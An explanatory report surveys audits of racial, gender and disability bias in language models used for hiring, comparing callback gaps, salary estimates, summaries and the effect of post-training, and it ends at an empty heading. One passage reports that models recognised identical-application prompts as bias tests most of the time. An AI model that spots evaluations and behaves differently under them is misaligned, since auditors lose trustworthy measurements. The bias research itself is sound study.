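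The models favoured White names in 85.1% of these tests and Black names in 8.6%. They favoured men's names in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. They favoured White men's names over Black men's in every test, and Black women's names over Black men's in two-thirds of tests.

The 85.1% is a share of tests, not a selection rate. A test counts in favour of White names whether their lead is two points or twenty, so the figure indicates how consistent the preference was but not how large. (Wilson and Caliskan describe 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation, but the racial percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of 27.)

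The rarity of the Black names may explain part of the gap. Wilson and Caliskan wanted the names to reflect the American population, so they chose White names that appear about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large body of text. An embedding model could respond to a name's rarity, whatever group the name signals. An embedding model gives only a similarity score, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that reads a résumé and answers yes or no.

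For *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024), An, Acquaye and colleagues asked five chatbots to write an email telling a job applicant the outcome of an application. The prompt did not specify the outcome or include a résumé. It gave a first name, usually a job title and sometimes a phrase about the applicant's qualifications. The researchers generated more than two million emails and calculated acceptance rates for White, Black and Hispanic men and women.

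In the comparison that covers all five models, Black women had the highest acceptance rate in three, White women in one and Hispanic women in one. Hispanic men had the lowest rate in three. White men did not lead in any of the five, although An, Acquaye and colleagues name them in their abstract as the most accepted group overall. The gap between the most and least accepted groups ranged from 1.60 percentage points in Meta's Llama2-70b to 3.78 points in GPT-3.5, where Hispanic women were the most accepted and Hispanic men the least.

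Names mattered most when the prompt was unclear about how qualified the applicant was. Mistral-7b, a small model, accepted at least 98% of applicants in every group with the label "highly qualified" and less than 1% with the label "not qualified". With the label "somewhat qualified", it accepted 52.8% of White men and 42.9% of White women.

### Higher scores for women, lower scores for Black men

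An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test in which GPT-3.5 scored about 361,000 full, fictitious résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew the schooling, experience, skills and name on each résumé at random instead of making matched pairs. In a sample this large, differences in qualifications average out between the groups.

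The researchers then calculated what would happen if an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants. The table compares each group with White men who had similar résumés.

| Group | Difference in score | Difference in chance of reaching 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

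The largest gap is between Black women and Black men, at 3.1 percentage points. At a selection rate of about 35%, this gap gives an impact ratio of about 0.91, which passes the four-fifths rule.

An audit that compared only Black and White applicants would have missed most of this. Black applicants as a whole scored just 0.07 points below White applicants, because Black women's higher scores nearly cancelled out Black men's lower ones.

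The pattern held in occupations with many women and in those with few. It also held when the researchers added a real job advertisement to the prompt, with or without an equal opportunity statement. GPT-3.5 favoured women more, and penalised Black men less, when the applicants came from California or New York than when they came from Florida, Georgia or Texas. The researchers suggest that the model may respond to a state's politics, but five states are too few to separate politics from the other differences between them.

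They later extended the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) reports that all five models scored women higher and that "most" scored Black men lower than White men. Elsewhere, the article describes both patterns as consistent across all five, so it is unclear whether any model was an exception.

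### Choosing between a man and a woman

Even a preference as small as half a point out of 100 can decide a choice between two similar candidates. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was more qualified. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again. The experiment covered 70 professions and produced 30,690 usable decisions.

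The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the man 43.1%, an impact ratio of 0.76 for men, which is below the four-fifths threshold. All 22 models significantly favoured women. Their combined results also showed a significant preference for women in every profession except carpenter, where the lead was too small to rule out chance. Women's lead tended to be larger in professions that employ more women, which suggests that occupational stereotypes affect the choice in addition to a general preference for women.

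In further versions of the experiment, changing the signs of gender changed the result. When Rozado added a line stating each candidate's sex, the women's share rose to 58.9%. When he replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label stood for the man, the difference between men and women disappeared. Adding either "he/him" or "she/her" to one candidate's name also helped that candidate slightly, and candidates with pronouns were chosen 53.0% of the time.

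The order of the CVs had a larger effect than gender. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 significantly favoured the first position. This preference cannot explain why they chose women more often than men. The names were swapped while the CVs stayed in the same order, so a model that always chose the first CV would choose a woman exactly half the time. Position may have made the gender gap smaller by determining some choices that would otherwise have depended on the names.

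Rozado also had the models rate each CV alone, from 1 to 10. Women's average rating was 0.09 standard deviations higher, and the difference was not significant in any individual model. Forcing a choice turned this barely detectable preference into a gap of nearly 14 percentage points. Because the CVs in each pair were closely matched, the result is more relevant to choosing between finalists than to the first sorting of a mixed pool.

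Rozado (2026) extended the method to decisions other than hiring in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a January 2026 report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. Rozado gave 20 models pairs of files for 12 decisions that benefit the person chosen, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and 12 that harm them, such as a layoff or an eviction.

When being chosen was a benefit, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time, or 54.1% when the file gave only a name and did not state the person's sex. When being chosen was a harm, they chose the man 51.3% of the time. Men therefore lost out less often in harmful decisions, such as layoffs, than in beneficial ones, such as promotions, which would not be expected if the models simply judged women more favourably. The preference for the first-listed person also became much weaker or vanished in the harmful decisions. One possible reason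 is that the files for those decisions differed more clearly, which would have reduced the influence of both name and position.

Ethnicity had much less effect than gender. When the files stated each person's ethnicity, the 20 models together chose White people slightly less often for benefits. When only the names indicated ethnicity, the selection rates were roughly equal. Selection rates for the harmful decisions did not differ significantly by ethnicity.

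### Fourteen models on the same test

These studies used different models and tasks, so they cannot show how models changed over time. Gao and colleagues gave all their models the same task, the yes/no screening described earlier. For gender, they compared 48,048 pairs of applicants per model, twice as many as for race. Each gap below is in percentage points and is listed with the group that was ahead. Gaps in brackets are too small to distinguish from zero.

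| Model | Release date in the paper | Share advanced in race test | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | White 2.12 | Men 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | (Black 0.35) | Women 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | Black 0.61 | Women 1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | Black 3.01 | Women 0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2024 | 46% | Black 0.70 | Women 0.41 |
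| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | (Black 0.16) | Women 0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | 40% | Black 0.37 | (Women 0.03) |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | (Black 0.16) | Women 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | Black 1.04 | Women 2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | November 2025 | 58% | Black 0.40 | No result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | Black 1.04 | Women 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | (Black 0.14) | (Men 0.11) |
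| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53% | Black 0.67 | Women 0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | Black 1.60 | Women 0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White names and the only one that significantly favoured men. Ten of the other twelve models with gender results significantly favoured women, although Gemma-4-31B's small gap is not significant after correction for the number of tests.

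Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between model generations. In their clearest example, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names and men, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names and women, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap by race or gender. They suggest that changes in post-training first pushed models past equal treatment and later brought them closer to it.

Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year before Anthropic released it, so either the date or the name is wrong. GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of applicants in the race test but 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same prompt and the same kind of profiles. Most other models advanced nearly the same share in both tests. The paper does not explain the difference, which makes GPT-oss-120b's results less reliable.

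### Did bias reverse between generations?

The claim that older models favoured White names and men is based on one model, GPT-3.5-turbo, the only one of the fourteen from 2023. Its results cannot establish what its whole generation did, because it did not favour men consistently in other experiments. In the scores that An, Huang and colleagues collected, GPT-3.5 gave women higher scores than men. In the emails that An, Acquaye and colleagues collected, it accepted women more often than men in all three ethnic groups, and White and Black applicants at similar rates. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, which might explain some of the disagreement, but the tasks also differed.

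The evidence that newer models favour women is much stronger than the evidence that they favour Black names. The preference for women appears in many models from several companies, and Rozado found it with other methods, as did An, Huang and colleagues. For race, Gao and colleagues publish only one gap per model and do not separate men from women, so an overall preference for Black names could hide a penalty for Black men like the one in GPT-3.5's scores.

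The gaps show little sign of narrowing steadily after 2024. The average lead for Black names was about 1.0 percentage point among the models that Gao and colleagues date to 2024, 0.5 among those from 2025 and 0.9 among those from 2026. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the test, had the third-largest gap. Women's lead fell sharply between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5, but the lead for Black names did not shrink.

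Gao and colleagues also report that the race and gender gaps rise and fall together across models, and take this as a sign that one mechanism in post-training produces both. Across the thirteen models with both results, the published gaps correlate at about 0.31. Without GPT-3.5-turbo, there is practically no correlation (about −0.07). Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names but only a moderate one in favour of women, while Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap in favour of women and no clear racial gap.

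The test also covers only one way of using a model. Gao and colleagues switched off the step-by-step reasoning that newer models can do before answering, and allowed a one-word reply. An employer might let the model reason or ask it to justify its decision. The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning affects the results. Rozado found that reasoning models favoured women about as much as other models did. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran their hiring ratings on two models with reasoning switched on, the small lead for Black names almost disappeared, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that reasoning was the cause.

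### Compared with human recruiters

Only two of the fourteen models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8B, had a racial gap as large as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues measured among employers. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was in the same direction as the employers', and Llama-3.1-8B's was in the opposite direction. Half of the models had a gap of 0.61 points or less.

Names changed fewer decisions in GPT-3.5-turbo, GLM-5.1 and Claude 3 Haiku than Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with employers might suggest, but the changes could be about as one-sided. Among the employers who treated the two groups differently, 71% favoured the White names. When two applicants got different answers from a model, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the White name 68% of the time, GLM-5.1 favoured the Black name 64% of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku favoured the woman 78% of the time.

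The models differ most from the human results on gender. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, companies' preferences for men and for women roughly cancelled out, whereas most of the models favour the same gender. Claude 3 Haiku advanced about 28% of women and 22% of men. Its impact ratio of 0.79 is the only one below four-fifths in the audit by Gao and colleagues.

### The newest models

Two audits from autumn 2026 cover more recent models, and neither found a clear racial or gender gap in the chatbots it tested. Vohra and Ravikiran tested Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5. Four of the five rated Black names slightly higher than White names, but none of these differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. Gao and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-397B and found that it favoured Black names by 1.04 points. The two results are compatible,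 since Vohra and Ravikiran had far fewer applications per model and could easily have missed a gap of that size in any one model.

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol with reasoning switched on. The researchers added a line at the top of each of 572 real CVs without names, giving either a name or the applicant's sex, ethnicity or region of origin. The models assessed each CV against a job description on seven criteria, and a formula combined the results into a score from 0 to 100.

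Women's names raised the average score by 0.23 points in GPT-6 Luna and 0.26 in GPT-6.1 Sol. The difference between Black and White names was 0.03 points or less in both models. None of these effects was statistically significant.

Random variation was much larger. When the researchers scored the unchanged CVs seven times, about 30% of the places on GPT-6 Luna's five-person shortlists differed between a typical run and the shortlist based on average scores. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figure was 18%. If GPT-6 Luna scored each version of a CV once, this variation alone would give the average difference between two groups a standard error of about 0.24 points. The audit could then easily have missed a 0.45-point advantage for women, the size An, Huang and colleagues found in GPT-3.5.

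Ul Haq and colleagues could detect smaller effects in JEV, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, because its scores barely changed between runs. On a 100-point scale, JEV scored Black names 0.24 points higher than White names, women's names 0.16 points higher than men's, and Asian names 0.11 points lower than White names. These differences were tiny but statistically significant. Laya, another decision model, instead gave slightly lower scores to both women's and Black names.

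Developers also publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic reports in the card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model performs similarly to earlier ones on prompts about "bias and integrity". This comparison does not include selection rates by gender or ethnic group.

None of the audits described here tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the current flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Results for earlier models may not apply to them, because successive models from one company can differ widely. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points and the later Haiku model by 0.41.

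## Why do studies of the same question disagree?

Even audits of the same model can reach opposite results, as they did on whether GPT-3.5 favours men or women. Those audits used different résumés, jobs and prompts, so comparing them cannot show which of these matters. Several experiments from 2026 help separate the causes by changing particular features of the test while keeping the candidates' qualifications the same.

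### Salary estimates and callbacks

Most models released since 2024 advance women slightly more often than men. But Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found that five models estimated higher salaries for men. They took 2,484 anonymised résumés from a public collection and made twelve versions of each, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral then estimated an annual salary for every version, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the men's versions.

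All twelve versions had the same work history, education and skills, but the men's and women's versions differed in wording as well as name. One introduced Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her) as an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while the matching man's version introduced Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him) as a "technical" professional and a "technical lead". A model that predicts higher pay for technical leads than for people managers would produce a gap here even if it ignored gender. Keita and colleagues chose such wording because people often describe men and women in these ways.

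To separate the effect of the name from that of the wording, they made mixed versions of 300 of the résumés, with a man's name on the feminine wording and a woman's name on the masculine wording. GPT-3.5 was no longer available, so this experiment covered four models. The figures below are percentages of the average estimate for the original women's versions. A positive figure means a higher estimate for the man's name or the masculine wording, and figures in brackets are too small to distinguish from zero.

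| Model and role | Name, title and pronouns | Wording | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, recruiter | (−0.41) | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek, recruiter | 1.47 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| Llama, recruiter | 1.33 | 2.34 | 3.67 |
| Mistral, recruiter | 1.19 | 2.48 | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior expert | (−0.19) | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek, senior expert | (0.45) | 1.51 | 1.96 |
| Llama, senior expert | 1.99 | 1.68 | 3.67 |
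| Mistral, senior expert | (0.47) | 2.85 | 3.32 |

Keita and colleagues attribute roughly a third to three fifths of the gap to the name, title and pronouns. That range covers only the four rows in which this effect was statistically significant, so it overstates the usual effect. The average over all eight rows is about 30% of the gap, and the wording accounts for the rest.

The conflict with the callback results largely disappears for GPT-4o-mini, which favoured women in the audit by Gao and colleagues and estimated higher salaries for men only when the masculine wording came with the name. Some conflict remains for DeepSeek, because a man's name raised its salary estimate when it played a recruiter, while DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women in the other audit. The two audits may have used different versions of the model.

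One possible reason is that a salary estimate is partly a forecast of what the market pays. Women earn less than comparable men on average, so a model could estimate lower pay for a woman even if it would readily interview her. Keita and colleagues did not test this explanation.

*Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, allows a closer comparison because the same six models both scored candidates and suggested their pay. The average difference between men's and women's scores was near zero (Bot Mutiny, *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening*, 2026). But when the prompt stated the applicant's sex, the models suggested 1.6% less pay for women (Antipov, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, 2026). An audit of average scores alone would have missed the difference in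 pay.

Studies of written recommendations can lead to yet another conclusion. In the main experiment by Keita and colleagues, the models described women with more words associated with warmth and men with more words associated with assertiveness. Most of this difference came from the models repeating wording from the résumés. When that wording was held constant, changing the name, title and pronouns had a significant effect in only one of sixteen comparisons, in which GPT-4o-mini used slightly fewer assertive words for men.

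### What a name signals

Most audits signal race or sex with a name alone and assume that another sign of the same group would give the same result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B, with 14.8 million prompts. The prompts came from users seeking advice about their health, a legal problem or the salary to ask for in a new job, so the experiment did not cover hiring decisions.

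The researchers signalled the user's race in four ways, with a first name, a direct statement, an earlier conversation by someone of that race, or a question in African American English. They measured how each cue changed the model's answers compared with the same question without a cue, then checked whether different cues changed the same answers. Two different lists of Black names had almost the same effect, with a correlation of about 0.99. The correlation was about 0.84 between names and direct statements, but only about 0.49 between dialect and the other cues.

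The type of cue affected the answers more than the user's group did. The shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, while the shifts for a single group correlated at about 0.66 across different types of cue.

The choice of cue could change which group was favored. Tonneau and colleagues compared the cues in nine combinations of model and topic. In eight of them, at least two cues gave clearly opposite racial gaps, and the same was true for gender. An auditor who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority may be wrong, so these figures measure how inconsistent the cues are, not how often an audit is mistaken.

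Studies disagree partly because every cue to race or gender also carries other information. A name can suggest citizenship or foreign origin as well as race and social class. A title can suggest marital status. Using "Mrs." instead of "Ms." changed the gender gap in GPT-3.5's salary estimates by about $570 in the recruiter role. Dialect changes the grammar of the whole question. OLMo2-7B never predicted from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect produced larger racial gaps in its answers than in the other two models' answers.

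A name may also fail to signal race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the race of users with Black names, it answered "Black" between 8.6% and 35.6% of the time, depending on the list of names. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, it answered "Black" 99.3% of the time. GPT-5.2's guess also predicted its salary advice better than the cue in the prompt did. It suggested salaries about $1,239 higher for users it took to be Black than for those it took to be White, while the cue itself had no clear additional effect. A name experiment can therefore find a small gap because the model did not connect the names with race, even if it would treat the groups differently when it did.

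Résumés often contain stronger cues, such as membership of a professional society for Black engineers. In a check by Keita and colleagues, four models identified the intended group in at least 98.5% of answers about the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, which listed affiliations of this kind. They identified the White versions as White in only 8% of answers, and in most of the rest they answered that they could not tell. A comparison of Black and White applicants can therefore also differ in whether the model can identify the applicant's background at all.

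In the PNAS paper, according to Antipov, replacing a direct statement of sex with names reversed the result for one of the six models. In occupations with a large pay gap, GPT-5.4 then suggested more pay for women than for men, while the other five models still suggested less.

### Rating, ranking and recognising a test

Another proposed explanation is that studies question models in different formats. In *FairFund-Bench*, Martin Lukk's 2026 study of charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalised some of the same groups when they ranked requests side by side. If this also happened in hiring, it would explain much of the disagreement between audits.

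Vohra and Ravikiran designed their audit to test this idea and specified their main test before collecting any data. They asked whether the difference between Black and White names would reverse when five models switched from rating job applicants to ranking them. They found no reversal. The estimated change between formats was 0.01 standard deviations, but the 95% interval, from −0.15 to 0.17, was too wide to rule out a reversal as large as Lukk's. Their larger follow-up provides stronger evidence, ruling out a ranking penalty for Black names as large as the biggest one Lukk had found for any group.

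Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's original charity requests through the same five models. Both original differences reappeared in the same direction, but neither was statistically significant. The reversal may therefore depend on something in the charity requests. They also allowed ties, so their result does not cover rankings in which the model must put one of two equal candidates first.

Two other kinds of format change had no detectable effect on the racial gap: rewording the instructions, which was tried in two ways, and asking the models to submit their answers through a software function, as an automated hiring system might. The order of the candidates did matter. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite the audit as evidence that rating versus ranking had an effect comparable to that of race or sex, but that effect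 came from being first on the list.

Vohra and Ravikiran also examined whether models can recognise bias tests. They showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what its purpose was. When the request contained four identical applications under names from four racial groups, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They did so just as often when the names all came from one group and the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The rate fell to 2% when the applications also differed in quality, and it was zero for single applications.

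Ties between otherwise identical applications are hard to interpret. The models tied every such set, whether the names signalled different races or only the hobbies differed. The ties may have come from a tendency to produce answers that look fair, or from the lack of any difference in merit. Experiments that submit one application at a time, like the one by Gao and colleagues, are less prone to this problem.

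The role a prompt gives the model can matter more than the applicant's gender. In the experiment by Keita and colleagues, changing the role from regular recruiter to senior HR expert shifted average salary estimates by 3.6% to 9.4% in four of the five models, raising them in three and lowering them in Mistral. Some technical settings also differed between the two roles, so the role may not explain the whole shift.

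The gender gap also depended on the prompt. When Keita and colleagues told the models to estimate the salary "based on the name only", the gap widened in eight of the ten combinations of model and role, although the prompt still contained the whole résumé. For Mistral in the recruiter role, it rose from 2.1% to 4.3%. But this instruction directs attention to the name as well as describing the job, so the wider gap does not measure uninstructed bias alone.

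### Opposite gaps that cancel out

Changing only the occupations in an audit can change its result. For the PNAS paper, six models from different developers, including Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, wrote 35,280 résumés for applicants in 98 American occupations. The prompts assigned each applicant's sex at random. The models then scored the applicants' suitability for the job.

The near-zero average combined gaps in opposite directions. Antipov reports that women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold no more than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. In simulated hiring, the lower scores reduced women's selection rate by 4.8 percentage points relative to men's in occupations that were less than 10% female.

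Suppose a model scores women 2.7% lower than men in male-dominated occupations and 2.7% higher in female-dominated ones. An auditor who tests ten occupations of each kind will find an average gap of zero. An auditor who tests fifteen male-dominated occupations and five female-dominated ones will find that the same model scores women 1.35% lower on average. If the proportions are reversed, the model scores women 1.35% higher.

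In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, argues that this cancelling-out explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. It can explain only some of the contradictions. Rozado found that models preferred women in nearly every profession, including most of those dominated by men, so no selection of those professions would have produced an average preference for men. An, Huang and colleagues likewise found that GPT-3.5 scored women higher both in occupations with few women and in those with many.

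In both Rozado's study and the PNAS paper, women did better relative to men in professions that employ more women, but the gap changed direction only in the PNAS paper.

The PNAS result, much like the one from Keita and colleagues, combines two effects. According to Antipov, both the wording of the résumés and the stated sex affected the scores. The models that wrote the résumés stressed friendliness and helpfulness more often for women. Even after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to sex, a program could identify the intended sex from the remaining text 81% of the time. When the researchers changed only the stated sex on a finished résumé, the models could score it differently.

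An audit that starts from identical résumés leaves out differences in wording, so it measures how a model treats people who present themselves in the same way. The PNAS design also captures what may happen when one model writes a person's application and another judges it. Neither approach is wrong, but they measure different things.

### Answers that change with almost any edit

Studies disagree partly because small edits can change a model's answers even when the edits favour no group. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) shows this with search models, which rank documents by how well they match a query. Its ranking experiment gave all the fictitious candidates in a pool the same name and ranked them, then gave them all a different name and ranked them again.

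All the candidates still shared one name, so none could gain an advantage over the others by belonging to a different group. But the top-ranked candidate changed in 17% of trials with pools of ten and 45.5% with pools of fifty. An auditor who changed one applicant's name in such a system could easily mistake this instability for discrimination. Keita and colleagues, citing a 2025 study by Seshadri and colleagues, note that edits unrelated to demographics can also change results.

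*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar instability in the summaries that a recruiter might read instead of the full résumé. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries of fictitious résumés with names from eight groups. The first three sentences of each summary had to state facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how the applicant suited the job.

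On average, the name made almost no difference to the length or tone of the summaries, and the factual sentences were also largely stable. Differences appeared mainly in a minority of fourth sentences, which is why the title refers to tails, the extreme ends of a distribution. For one applicant for a chief executive's job, Llama mentioned an "ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's. The first version scored 0.08 and the second 0.90 on an automatic measure of how strongly the text portrays someone as taking charge. Because the phrases are so similar, the measure may exaggerate the difference a human reader would notice.

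Nghiem and colleagues tested whether the wording affected decisions by having two models score applicants from 1 to 10 based on the résumé, the whole summary or only its fourth sentence. Gemma, a small Google model, wrote the summaries in this test. The table shows how often the same application received scores on opposite sides of a cutoff of 6 under two different names.

| Judge | Résumé | Whole summary | Fourth sentence only |
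|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.6% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| Gemma | 2.9% | 4.4% | 10.2% |

When the judges scored the résumés directly, some groups consistently received higher scores than others. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the fourth sentence, the differences between group averages were no longer significant, but changing the name altered more individual decisions. The sentence would therefore look fairer than the résumé in a comparison of selection rates but less fair in a comparison of flip rates.

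Random variation accounts for much of this instability. Nghiem and colleagues also generated the summaries twice under the same name. Of the applications whose fourth sentence changed unusually much under a new name, 72% to 88% also changed unusually much when the name stayed the same. But race also mattered, since large changes were usually more common between names from different racial groups than between names from the same group. The difference in the names' length had no effect.

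### What a null result can show

A null result, in which an audit finds no significant difference, is more useful the more tightly it limits how large the true difference could be. Young and Matthews tested 17 models, some in several configurations, on fictitious patients in pain. In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons by race and sex was significant after correction. For ratings of pain severity, the data excluded any difference larger than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. For decisions about strong opioids, the smaller study also found no significant difference, but it could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points, which would be serious discrimination.

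In hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran obtained a much tighter limit. Across their five models, the callback gap was 0.2 percentage points in favour of White names, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points in favour of White names to 0.2 points in favour of Black names. That interval excludes an average gap as large as the 2.1 points Kline and colleagues found among employers.

It also excludes an average lead for Black names as large as the 0.9 points Gao and colleagues found in models from 2026. The two audits therefore disagree about the typical size of the lead, although they have only one model in common. The applicant profiles may explain part of the disagreement. Vohra and Ravikiran used only twelve in hiring, and if few of those applicants were close to the cutoff, changing the name would rarely have changed the decision.

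Even when a study shows that the average gap between groups is small at most, gaps within particular occupations can be larger, as the PNAS paper shows. Individual decisions can also change arbitrarily without affecting the average, because the changes cancel out across groups. Repeating the same input can help an employer find applications with unstable answers, but finding a gap within an occupation requires enough applications in that occupation to test it separately.

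A null result also applies only to the configuration the auditor tested. In Young and Matthews's research, the share of responses that gave the same White male patient the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. If an employer changes the model, the prompt or the form of the answer after an audit, the null result may no longer apply.

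## Where does the bias come from, and do models share it?

A language model can acquire a hiring bias during pretraining (the stage that produces the base model), during post-training, or during use if it learns from its own past hires. Gao and colleagues suspected post-training but tested only finished models.

Two experiments from 2026 included base models, and in both, post-training on average moved the models' choices towards women and Black applicants. Their results differ on whether the shift towards Black applicants occurs across models generally or comes from a few of them. Post-training also left disabled applicants worse off in one experiment and older applicants worse off in the other.

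### Ten models before and after post-training

Wang and colleagues tested 20 post-trained models and 9 base models on 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they created résumés for 100 fictitious candidates, drawing education, experience and skills from official statistics on what the occupation requires. They made eight versions of each résumé, one for every combination of sex, race (Black or White) and disability (reported or not). A block near the top stated all three, along with the candidate's right to work. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates.

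The researchers estimated the effect of each label with this regression:

ln(odds of choosing the first candidate) = Σ *β* × (difference in group) + Σ *γ* × (difference in qualifications) + *δ* × (difference in position)

Each *β* is the log discrimination ratio for one group. The post-trained models selected women 13% more often than men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. All 20 models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates. The effect of disability varied more, and some models favoured disabled candidates. Black men did better than White men, so there was no sign of the penalty for Black men that An, Huang and colleagues found in GPT-3.5.

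The researchers then matched ten of the post-trained models with their base versions. In these pairs, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

These increases start from very small effects. The table converts the regression results into the chance that a model picks the first of two candidates who differ only in the characteristic shown. It also gives the number of years of education that would have the same effect as the label.

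| Candidates | Chance, base | Chance, post-trained | Years of education, base | Years of education, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman against man | 50.6% | 53.2% | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Black against White | 50.5% | 52.4% | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Disabled against non-disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% | −1.6 | −0.9 |

The base models chose almost at random, giving little weight even to qualifications. Post-training raised the weight of each qualification by 235% to 352%. Measured in years of education, the advantages for women and Black candidates barely changed, and the disability penalty fell by almost half. Measured against other qualifications, the two advantages grew by up to about half, and the disability penalty fell by roughly a quarter or more.

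An applicant's chances depend on the selection rate, which post-training changed. Much of this change may have happened because post-training made the models' choices far less random, which strengthened their weak preferences between groups along with their preferences for better qualifications.

### Credentials and missing information

Wang and colleagues looked for two patterns that economists have described in human employers. In the first, an employer gives more credit for the same credentials when the candidate belongs to a disadvantaged group, perhaps because earning them suggests greater ability. The post-trained models gave this extra credit for general skills. A one-standard-deviation increase in skills added 0.19 to the log odds of selection for a non-disabled White man and 0.32 for an otherwise identical woman. The figures for Black and disabled candidates were similar to the woman's.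 Work experience also counted for more if the candidate was a woman or Black, but for less if disabled.

In the second pattern, an employer who lacks information about a candidate is more likely to assume the worst about candidates from some groups. The résumés described skills only under past jobs, so candidates without work experience had no employment section and no skills listed. Among these candidates, the women's advantage was about 10%, compared with 15% among those with experience. The disability penalty was about 11%, compared with 7%. In the matched pairs, post-training significantly increased the penalty for missing information for women, Black candidates and disabled candidates.

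For an average candidate, the researchers estimate that post-training changed the log odds through these two channels as follows:

| Group | Credit for credentials | Missing information | Actual change after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.140 | −0.014 | +0.101 |
| Black candidates | +0.061 | −0.011 | +0.077 |
| Disabled candidates | +0.037 | −0.015 | −0.053 |

The channels do not explain the penalty against disabled candidates. They put these candidates last, as in the actual results, but together they would have made them slightly better off. The loss must come from something else, such as a penalty for the label itself, whatever the candidate's credentials.

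The credential figures are also less certain than they look. The regression measures skills as a distance from the average, so for an average candidate skills should add nothing, leaving mainly education and experience. Post-training's effect on the reward for education was not significant at the 5% level for any group.

### Evidence from inside Olmo 3

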